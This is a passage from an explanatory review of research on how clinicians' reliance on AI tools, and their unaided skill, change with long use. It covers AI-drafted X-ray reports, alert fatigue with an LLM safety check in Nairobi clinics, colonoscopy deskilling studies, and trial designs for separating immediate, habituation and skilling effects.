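The comparison with other scans makes a general change in staffing or workload an unlikely cause, but it doesn't show what the radiologists changed about how they read the scans. They may have learned to use the AI's marks efficiently or searched the rest of the lung less. Measuring the habituation effect, the difference long use makes to assisted work, would also require a comparison with first-time users of the same software.

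### Approving drafted X-ray reports

Radiologists can also change how they use a tool over a much shorter series of cases. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, a 2025 study led by Eun Kyoung Hong, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI-drafted reports in seven successive batches. Their average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

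If the batches were equal in size, the radiologists approved about six more drafts unchanged in the last batch of 108 than in the first. This is a problem if they had started to let errors through, but not if they had only stopped making trivial changes to wording. Their faster reading is also ambiguous, since practice with the test could by itself have saved them several seconds per image.

According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, radiologists approved 68.9% of AI-drafted reports for normal X-rays but 52.6% for abnormal ones. A later batch with a higher share of normal images would therefore have a higher approval rate even if the radiologists' standards stayed the same.

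Hong's team acknowledges that greater acceptance did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. It wants prospective studies in real clinics to test whether long exposure to AI drafts changes what radiologists are willing to accept.

### When clinicians disregard alerts

Reliance can also fall over time. Clinicians with alert fatigue reject more of the tool's correct advice, which raises *r*. Some of the best evidence on how clinicians respond to AI alerts comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda has used successive versions of a safety check called AI Consult, which sends the clinician's notes to a language model that looks for errors and suggests corrections. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

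The first version of the tool, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that clinicians used the tool in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later, and that their confidence in it grew. They rated the advice in only 31% of cases, but 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

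Those ratings were probably a poor guide to safety. In Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues' *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 cases and found no harmful advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, a sample of 100 cases would almost always include some harmful advice, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

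The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how easily such a design can cause alert fatigue. In early tests, red alerts kept appearing because clinicians had left out patient history that Penda did not expect them to record. Closing one red alert could also set off another. The developers fixed the fault and made the threshold for a red alert less strict.

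Penda then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last output on at least one part of the visit was still red.

| | Clinicians with alerts | Clinicians without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, at the start | 35–40% | 35–40% |
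| Visits left in red, later | 20% | 40% |
| Visits that started red, at the start | 45% | 45–50% |
| Visits that started red, at the end | 35% | 45–50% |

At first, the alerts barely changed what clinicians did. Penda found that this was because the software was often slow and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicines. Penda cut the software's average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the alerts further. It also coached clinicians and told each of them how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues'. Because several changes overlapped, the study can't show which ones worked.

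The improvement did not last among clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates, who slipped back towards the end of the 11-week study. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians were disengaged from the tool in general.

The fall in visits that started red is better evidence of learning. It concerns the first output on each part of a visit, before the clinician has responded to any alert about that part. The silent alerts also show that the change did not happen among colleagues without the tool, so a general change in patients or software is an unlikely explanation. Clinicians may simply have learned to write notes that satisfy the software. However, independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that some of the care improved as well. (OpenAI, which makes the underlying language model, funded the study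 and took part in the analysis.)

The left-in-red rate has the same weakness as any measure of agreement, because clinicians can be right to disagree with the tool. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final alert about the diagnosis was red, compared with 21% where it was green. The colours are therefore informative, but more than half of the diagnoses left in red contained no clinically meaningful error in the reviewers' judgement. Coaching clinicians to clear every red alert could teach them to defer to the tool even when their own diagnosis is sound.

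A follow-up trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested the tool without extra incentives to use it. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who saw about 9,700 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant.

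An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from this trial and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4%. Clinicians at Penda seem to have had a bigger problem with neglecting good advice than with accepting bad advice. But only 42 of the alerts contained unsafe or inappropriate advice, so an estimate of how often clinicians caught it would have a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points. The figures are also totals for the whole 12-week trial, so they can't show whether clinicians' responses changed as they got used to the alerts.

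Advice can cause fatigue even when it isn't wrong. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. An alert about a baby's raised heart rate led her to a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed and which she says she would otherwise have missed. If she dismissed half of the alerts, she might be skipping only the unhelpful ones or losing patience with all of them.

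Clinicians may dismiss more alerts over time because they have learned to filter out trivial ones or because they have alert fatigue. To tell these apart, experts could grade a sample of alerts by importance without knowing how the clinician responded. A clinician who dismisses more trivial alerts but still acts on the important ones has learned to filter. If she dismisses more of both, alert fatigue is the likelier explanation.

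## Whether clinicians keep their skill without the tool

Using an AI tool can change how well a clinician works without it. This matters for oversight because a doctor can only catch a growth that the tool missed if she can find it herself. Suppose 100 patients each have a growth in the bowel. The tool misses 10 of the growths, and a doctor working alone would find 70%, whether or not the tool detects them. She therefore catches 7 of the tool's 10 misses. If her detection rate falls by a fifth, to 56%, she catches 5 or 6. One or two more patients in 100 then have a missed growth while the tool is running, but when the tool stops working, she finds 56 growths instead of 70.

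Hospitals also withdraw tools permanently. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, says that her endoscopy unit at Stanford tried an AI tool for three months and didn't keep it. Doctors there found precancerous growths in 40.1% of examinations with the tool and 41.8% without it.

### Lost skill, missing skill and lower effort

A clinician who does badly without the tool may have lost a skill through lack of practice or, if still a trainee, may never have acquired it. The clinician may also have the skill but put in less effort.

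In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) worry mainly about trainees. An experienced surgeon can check the AI's recommendation against her own past cases, but a trainee may start from the recommendation and become good at checking answers without learning to produce them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* raises the same worry about trainees in ultrasound, but notes that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in that field.

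Experiments outside medicine suggest that effort can drop quickly. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes randomised experiments in mathematics and reading in which people gave up sooner and did worse unaided straight after brief help from an AI. They are unlikely to have lost the skills in so short a time. The paper also describes high-school students who did better than others while practising mathematics with unrestricted AI but worse in a later test without it, which looks more like a failure to learn. A version of the AI designed as a tutor largely avoided the harm.

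### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate counts a patient with five adenomas only once, and it depends on who the patients are, since adenomas are more common in men and older people.

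*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. Because the centres were in a trial, the AI was on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done on days when the AI was off. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

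| Examinations without AI | Before the tool arrived | After | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.01) |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the tool was introduced, adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

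On the AI-on days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, higher than the 22.4% on AI-off days but lower than the 28.4% before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier randomised trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their control groups had also got worse at working without it. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before. The Polish figures could also have arisen because the later patients had fewer adenomas.

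### Other explanations for the fall

Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more rushed in the second period, and the patients may have differed from those in the first. The study has no data on how long doctors spent searching the bowel, or on their attention or effort, so it can't show whether they hurried.

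The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The age adjustment used only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season changed between the two periods.

The fall was also very uneven.

| Centre | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
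|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Rates fell most at the centres where they started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, where an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why the fall was concentrated in two centres, but not why the average for all four fell.

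The doctors had also used the tool very little. They averaged 39 examinations each with AI (734 in total), plus some of the first 100 examinations at each centre, which the researchers excluded to give doctors time to get used to the tool. It seems unlikely that someone with 28 years' experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma after a few dozen assisted examinations. Lower effort on days without AI, a heavier workload or different patients are all more plausible explanations.

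*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes the weaker criticism that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with finding no significant fall in the other two measures. But adenomas per examination fell by 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. For advanced adenomas, the margin of error is so wide that the true number could have fallen by nearly half.

In one of several letters the journal published about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor whose tool reliably spots polyps may practise spotting them less and concentrate on exposing the whole lining or deciding which polyps matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. This view is reasonable for work with the tool, but the reallocation doesn't help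 a patient whose doctor misses an adenoma on a day when the tool is off.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that the study did not count sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues agree in their reply that deskilling could be worse for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They describe their study as hypothesis-generating and say researchers still have to determine whether the effect is real.

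### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they lost it. The study measured how often the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

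| | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have ended anywhere from about 23%, a fall, to about 31%, a rise. That range narrowly rules out a fall as large as the Polish one, but not a fall of 3 or 4 points.

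The experienced doctors did no better with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divide in interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, while most late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using the tool. Doctors who ignore a tool are unlikely to lose skill because of it.

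The result for the less experienced doctors is hard to interpret for a different reason. They would normally have improved in the 17 months or so that passed, on average, between their examinations in the first phase and those in the last. That improvement could have hidden a loss caused by the AI, and the trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. Three of the seven also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

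Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues found no decline among doctors who were still using AI. They studied a hospital in Yokohama that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors worked both with and without it for three years. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

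The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, although it notes that the study covered one hospital and that the research team included developers of the tool. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, are less reassured. The study compared two matched groups of 2,356 patients, and doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. Henry and East suggest that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths. They also warn that if AI mainly helps doctors find more tiny adenomas, the detection rate may no longer indicate how well a doctor protects patients from cancer.

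In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Yokohama researchers answer that the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, so AI should have made little difference to finding them. They think the two groups probably differed in ways that the matching didn't account for. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens their result, because a similar unmeasured difference between earlier and later patients could have hidden a decline in unaided detection.

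### Evidence that AI can teach

Some trainees may learn more with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with an AI tool and three who had trained without one. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also found more sessile serrated lesions (12.5% against 7.1%) and took about a minute longer to search the bowel. Orzeszko and colleagues think the tool's frequent alerts, including the false ones, taught these doctors to look more carefully.

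This result is less certain than 6,000 examinations would suggest, because only six doctors did them. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If such rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by at least as much as the groups in this study about one time in five. Nobody recorded the six doctors' detection rates during training, so the better doctors may have been in the AI group.

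*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study of 12 residents learning to assess breast ultrasound. Those who learned with computer assistance scored an average of 52 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. This supports AI as a teaching aid, but clinicians may learn much less from using a tool in their daily work than from using it in a lesson.

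In the Penda Health study in Nairobi, clinicians with the AI made fewer errors in their first drafts, so they may have learned from it during ordinary work. Korom and colleagues saw the same improvement when they looked only at the patient history, so the improvement did not come only from history alerts that led to a better diagnosis later in the same visit. But the tool was still running, and clinicians knew it would check their notes. The study did not test them after taking the tool away.

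### Testing clinicians with the tool off

A good test starts with a record of each clinician's performance before the hospital introduces the tool. The hospital then schedules periods without the tool and assigns patients to them at random, so that clinicians can't keep it on for difficult cases. Testing on AI-off days between AI-on days shows how clinicians would cope with an outage, while testing after the tool is permanently removed shows how they would do at a hospital that doesn't have it.

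The study also needs a comparison group of similar clinicians who never used the tool. Suppose the unaided detection rate falls from 28% to 22% among clinicians who used it, and from 28% to 25% over the same months among those who never did. Only 3 points of the 6-point drop are then attributable to the tool. The skilling effect is the difference in unaided performance between former users and never-users, here −3 points.

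To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point fall caused by the tool, such a study would need about 1,700 examinations in each group both before and after, or nearly 7,000 in total. Differences between doctors would raise that number. Judging one doctor is harder still, because with 100 examinations before and 100 after, the margin of error for the change in her detection rate is about 12 points.

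Radiologists are easier to test than endoscopists because they can all read the same images with known diagnoses. Researchers can prepare two sets of equal difficulty, so that nobody sees the same case twice, and randomise which set each radiologist reads first. They could use recorded video in the same way to test whether endoscopists recognise polyps, but not how well endoscopists move the camera to expose them.

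Researchers could separate lost skill from lower effort by announcing some tool-off sessions as assessments and leaving others unannounced. If former users do as well as never-users when they know they are being assessed but worse when they don't, they still have the skill and are probably trying less hard in the unannounced sessions. Search times and eye tracking would help confirm this.

Repeating the tests a week, a month and several months after the tool is removed would show whether performance recovers. A doctor who had been relying on the tool's marks might recover within days, once she notices that polyps are no longer marked. A doctor who had lost the skill would probably need weeks of practice, and a trainee who never acquired it would need teaching.

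Vaishya and Vaish propose regular assessments in which trainees make a diagnosis and a treatment plan before seeing the AI's, then explain what the AI added and where it might be wrong. The assessments should include cases that the tool gets wrong, because trainees' average accuracy could stay steady while their ability to find what the tool misses declines.

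## Trials that separate first use from repeated use

The clot-detector records and the colonoscopy studies both lacked the comparison groups needed to show how long-term use of a tool affects clinicians. A randomised trial can provide those groups, but most trials of AI advice don't. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials in which people made repeated decisions with an algorithm's help, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 of the 274 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after people lost access to the tool.

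That count is approximate because an AI program searched for and screened the trials, and one person then checked the data it extracted. But a few misclassified trials would not change the overall conclusion. Three quarters of the trials used laboratory tasks or written cases, and the median participant made 28 decisions, probably too few to form the habits a clinician would have in their second year of using a tool.

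### Randomising cases

In 52 of the trials, researchers randomised individual decisions, so each participant had the tool for some cases and not others. This is easy to do in a hospital, for example by showing alerts only for patients with even record numbers. It also lets researchers compare each clinician's decisions with and without the tool, so differences in skill between clinicians largely cancel out.

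The drawback, as with Ben-Michael and colleagues' method, is that what the clinician learns from the tool can affect how she handles the comparison cases. *A pragmatic parallel arm randomized-controlled trial*, which tests warnings about antipsychotic drugs for older patients, randomises physicians because a physician who has received one warning may avoid the drugs from then on, including for patients in the comparison group. *Computer-Based Driving in Dementia Decision Tool With Mail Support* randomises physicians for the same reason.

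Randomising cases can also be dangerous, because the trial itself can cause omission errors. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice*, the protocol for a trial of alerts for family doctors, points out that a doctor who sees an alert about one patient may assume the next patient has no problem if no alert appears.

Carryover does not always distort results much. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers 234 articles about mental health trials, found that about one in eight people in comparison groups typically received the treatment being tested. The main causes were clinicians who treated both groups and conversations between people in different groups. However, trials that compared randomising by group with randomising by individual gave little evidence that the choice changed the measured effect. The main concern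 in those trials was that patients would receive the wrong treatment, which is a different problem from a change in the clinician's habits.

Showing people a tool's output for only some cases can also change how they use it in those cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that people like to decide consistently, so someone who sees a risk score only some of the time may ignore it altogether. Their main example is the Wisconsin bail trial, in which one judge saw the score only for even-numbered cases. Hospitals usually use a tool they have bought for every patient, and a trial of this kind doesn't test that.

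### Randomising clinicians

Most trials in the review (189 of 274) randomised people, and in 124 of these, each person either always or never had the tool. This design prevents carryover between a clinician's cases and gives a fair estimate of the total effect of having the tool.

A tool's total effect can hide opposite trends. Suppose a tool raises clinicians' accuracy by 8 percentage points at first, but long use then lowers it by 4. A trial that measures only the total effect would find a gain of 4 points. It would find the same gain for a tool that didn't help at first but raised accuracy by 4 points as clinicians learned to use it. A hospital has reason to worry about the first tool, because its benefit has shrunk with use, and to give clinicians more time with the second.

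Plotting the gain month by month helps only partly. If the gain shrinks, clinicians may have become worse at using the tool, or the patients may have changed in a way that makes the tool less useful to everyone.

### Four effects and how they add up

Wang and Baiocchi separate these possibilities by comparing clinicians who work at the same time, *t*, but have different histories with the tool. They define four effects.

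| Effect | Symbol | Average outcome at time *t* for | Minus the average outcome at time *t* for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | τ | Clinicians who have had the tool for every case | Clinicians who have never had it |
| Immediate | δ | Clinicians using it for the first time | Clinicians who have never had it |
| Habituation | Δ | Clinicians who have had it for every case | Clinicians using it for the first time |
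| Skilling | λ | Clinicians who had it for every earlier case and have just lost it | Clinicians who have never had it |

The outcome can be anything that researchers can average, such as accuracy or the share of patients who recover. First-time users appear in both the immediate and the habituation effect, with opposite signs, so they cancel when the two are added:

τ = δ + Δ

Suppose that in the third period of a trial, clinicians who have never had the tool are right in 80% of cases, first-time users in 88%, long-term users in 84%, and those who have just lost access to it in 77%. The immediate effect is +8 points and the habituation effect is −4, which add up to a global effect of +4. The skilling effect is −3, so the clinicians who no longer have the tool have lost some unaided skill or are making less effort.

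If none of the effects is exactly zero, six combinations of signs are possible for the first three.

| Immediate | Habituation | Global | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | A polyp detector helps from the first day, and doctors then learn to ignore the bubbles it marks |
| + | − | + | Nurses respond well to a new alert, later dismiss some valid warnings, but still do better than without it |
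| + | − | − | A mammography tool helps until readers search unmarked areas so little that they miss more cancers than they would alone |
| − | + | + | A tool's marks confuse radiologists at first, but they learn which ones to trust and become more accurate than before |
| − | + | − | The radiologists learn, but they still do worse than they would without the tool |
| − | − | − | An alert distracts nurses from the start, and they later also come to rely on its silence |

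A benefit can fade because clinicians accept more wrong advice or reject more right advice, and researchers can't tell which from the signs alone. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing clinicians to find out. Researchers could also calculate the habituation effect separately for the catch rate and the rate of wrongly rejected advice.

The same definitions help explain why a tool's effect changes over time. Suppose the tool raised accuracy by 10 points in the first period, when all its users were new to it, but the global effect fell to 4 points by the third period, when first-time users gained 8. Then 2 points of the fall come from something that also affects newcomers, such as a change in patients or growing experience with the work. The other 4 come from long use. The pulmonary embolism study could not separate these causes because it had no randomly assigned first-time users in later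 years.

### The stepped double wedge

To measure all four effects, a trial needs clinicians with each kind of history with the tool in every period after the first. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design they call a stepped double wedge. Researchers divide the trial into periods and randomly assign each clinician to a schedule. Some clinicians always have the tool and some never do. Others start without it and get it at staggered times, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered times.

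With four periods there are eight schedules. The last column shows how Wang and Baiocchi's formula would divide 100 clinicians among them.

| Schedule | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | On | On | On | On | 15 |
| Always off | Off | Off | Off | Off | 18 |
| Starts in period 2 | Off | On | On | On | 12 |
| Starts in period 3 | Off | Off | On | On | 13 |
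| Starts in period 4 | Off | Off | Off | On | 15 |
| Stops in period 2 | On | Off | Off | Off | 8 |
| Stops in period 3 | On | On | Off | Off | 9 |
| Stops in period 4 | On | On | On | Off | 10 |

In period 3, the 25 long-term users are the always-on clinicians and those who will stop in period 4. The 33 who have never had the tool are the always-off clinicians and those who will start in period 4. The 13 who start in period 3 are the first-time users, and the 9 who stop in period 3 have just lost the tool. Researchers average the outcomes in each of these four groups and calculate the differences between the averages.

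| Effect in period 3 | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Global | 25 long-term users − 33 never-users |
| Immediate | 13 first-time users − 33 never-users |
| Habituation | 25 long-term users − 13 first-time users |
| Skilling | 9 who just lost the tool − 33 never-users |

These period 3 calculations don't use the two remaining schedules, in which clinicians start or stop using the tool in period 2. Those schedules could still be useful, for example to show whether unaided skill recovers with time in clinicians who lost the tool in period 2.

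The group sizes come from a minimax calculation, which minimizes the worst-case total error across all four effects. The always-off group is the largest because estimating three of the four effects requires people who have never used the tool. The groups that lose the tool are the smallest because only the estimate of the skilling effect requires people who have just lost it.

The length of a period also affects what a trial measures. Wang and Baiocchi assume for simplicity that each clinician decides one case per period, so a first-time user has no earlier experience with the tool. If a period lasts three months, a clinician may develop habits during it, and the measured "immediate" effect will include some habituation. Researchers could avoid this by analysing only each clinician's first few dozen cases with the tool.

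### Ordinary stepped-wedge trials

Hospitals are more familiar with the ordinary stepped wedge, in which every site starts without the tool and gets it at a randomly assigned time. Such trials already include both new and experienced users, but the usual analysis ignores this difference by assuming that the tool's effect is immediate and constant.

Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, show how badly this can go wrong. They distinguish study time, counted from the start of the trial, from exposure time, counted from when a site got the treatment. If the effect changes with exposure time, the usual analysis produces a weighted sum of the effects at each exposure time, and some of the weights can be negative. For a trial in which sites start at four different times, and with a plausible degree of similarity between patients at the same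 site, their formula gives:

estimate = 0.90 × effect in the 1st period of use + 0.30 × 2nd − 0.05 × 3rd − 0.15 × 4th

Suppose a tool raises accuracy by 1, 2, 6 and then 10 points in successive periods as clinicians learn to use it. The average gain is 4.75 points, but the trial's estimate would be −0.3 points, which would make the tool look slightly harmful even though it helped in every period. If the gains came in the reverse order, fading from 10 points to 1, the estimate would be 10.6 points, which is larger than the gain in any period.

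Kenny and colleagues solve this by letting the effect vary with exposure time and then averaging it over the period of interest. Their method would suit many hospital trials. But in an ordinary stepped wedge trial, nobody loses the tool, so researchers can't measure the skilling effect. By the last period everyone has the tool, which leaves no comparison group.

*Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (Basse, Ding and Toulis, 2019) presents an earlier wedge design for effects that fade, as when customers start to ignore repeated promotional emails. Wang and Baiocchi extended it by adding the staggered stops and the groups that always or never have the tool.

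### Growing deference in numbers

The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of design, as a simple model shows. Suppose an AI tool is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases. Clinicians who can't see its advice reach the same answer in 70% of cases, while first-time users agree with it in 80% and long-term users in 95%. Each group is as likely to agree with the tool when it is wrong as when it is right.

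| | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy | Right when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 70% | 66% | 30% |
| First use | 80% | 74% | 20% |
| Long use | 95% | 86% | 5% |

Long-term users are right in 86% of all cases. They follow right advice in 85.5% of cases (0.9 × 95%) and reject wrong advice in 0.5% (0.1 × 5%). The same calculation gives 74% for first-time users (72% + 2%).

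The immediate effect on accuracy is +8 points and the habituation effect is +12, so this tool would belong in the first row of the table of signs. The two effects on the catch rate once clinicians can see the advice (the last column) are −10 and −15. As in the clot-detector example, a trial that measured only accuracy would miss this drop. The tool alone, at 90%, would still beat the clinicians.

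Real clinicians usually agree more with right advice than with wrong advice, so the model gives an exaggerated result. A real trial can compare all three groups only if the software logs the tool's advice for clinicians who can't see it, as Penda's did.

Wang and Baiocchi also suggest dividing the effect on outcomes by the rise in agreement to get the average benefit per decision the advice changed. In this example, first-time users gain 8 points of accuracy when agreement rises by 10 points, and long-term users gain 20 when it rises by 25. The ratio is 0.8 for both groups, so long-term users are only following the tool more often. If they had learned when to follow it, the ratio would have risen. This calculation assumes that nobody abandons an answer because the AI agrees with it, which is plausible for most clinicians.

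### The error from randomising cases

In the same model, if researchers randomise cases instead, a clinician has the tool for only half of her cases and develops only half of the extra deference. In the long run, she agrees with 87.5% of the advice she sees, instead of 95%. Her accuracy with the tool is 80%, so the trial measures a gain of 14 points over working alone, whereas clinicians who always had the tool would gain 20 points.

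Wang and Baiocchi derive a general formula for this long-run error:

bias = −(1 − *p*) × (1 − 2*e*) × *b*

*p* is the share of cases with the tool on, and *e* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. The carryover, *b*, is how much constant use eventually raises agreement above its level at first use. In the example, *b* is 0.15, which gives the shortfall of 6 points. If *b* is 0.2, half the cases are assisted and the AI is right 90% of the time, the bias is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08, so the trial understates the benefit by 8 points.

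Overestimating the catch rate is worse for patient safety. In the example, the trial would find that clinicians catch 12.5% of the AI's errors, but they would catch 5% once the tool was on for every patient.

The direction and size of the bias depend on how clinicians change. Wang and Baiocchi derive formulas for two other patterns, one in which clinicians learn which advice to trust and another, alert fatigue, in which each wrong output makes them less willing to follow the next. For alert fatigue, *b* is how far agreement would fall if every output were wrong.

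| Pattern | Long-run bias | With *p* = 0.5, *e* = 0.1, *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growing deference | −(1 − *p*) × (1 − 2*e*) × *b* | −8 points |
| Learning which advice to trust | −(1 − *p*) × *b* | −10 points |
| Alert fatigue | +(1 − *p*) × (1 − 2*e*) × *e* × *b* | +0.8 points |

The trial overstates the benefit when clinicians develop alert fatigue, because those who see half of the alerts get half as tired of them. The bias is small here because only one output in ten is wrong. All three models assume that using the tool doesn't change unaided work. If it does, the comparison cases will be biased as well.

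Raji and Liu had earlier found similar errors in the measured effect on decisions rather than outcomes. They imagine two trials with two identical judges. In the first trial, each judge sees the algorithm's advice for half of the cases. In the second, one judge always sees it and the other never does. If judges respond more to advice they see more often, the first trial gives a smaller effect, and the gap is half of this carryover multiplied by the average difference between the advice and what the judge would have decided alone. Suppose a tool recommends antibiotics for 30 percentage points more patients than doctors would treat, and constant use makes doctors 20 points likelier to follow it when they disagree. A trial that randomised patients would then understate the rise in prescribing by 3 points.

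They also describe the opposite error. A ward team may have time to act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings. If the trial hides half of the warnings, the team can respond to a larger share of the rest than it could in normal use, so the trial overstates the tool's influence.

The researchers who ran the Wisconsin bail trial tested for carryover and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu object that the test looked for effects of case order. It would miss a habit that depends on the share of a judge's cases that come with a score, because reordering the cases doesn't change that share. In their simulations with the court's data, changing which judges saw the score altered the estimated effect up to tenfold for non-white women but barely for white men. The simulated judges' behavior was built into the model, so the simulations show that the error could be large, but not that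 it was large in the real trial.

### Crossover studies and washout periods

In a crossover study, the same clinicians read cases with the tool in one session and without it in another. Nuutinen and Leskelä (2023), in *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, found this design in 12 of 29 studies that compared clinicians with and without a machine-learning tool. Such studies also matter to companies, because US rules require makers of some image-reading tools to show that readers do better with the tools. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) notes that a trial in real clinical conditions may be impractical for a rare disease because it would need so many patients.

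Researchers leave a gap between the sessions, called a washout period, so that readers forget the images. The gap ranged from a few hours to two months in the crossover studies that Nuutinen and Leskelä found. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reports a median gap of 14 days in 68 radiology experiments where memory could have affected the results. Earlier research it cites found that memory for images was slightly better than chance after gaps of up to a few days, and that no conscious memory remained after 50 days.

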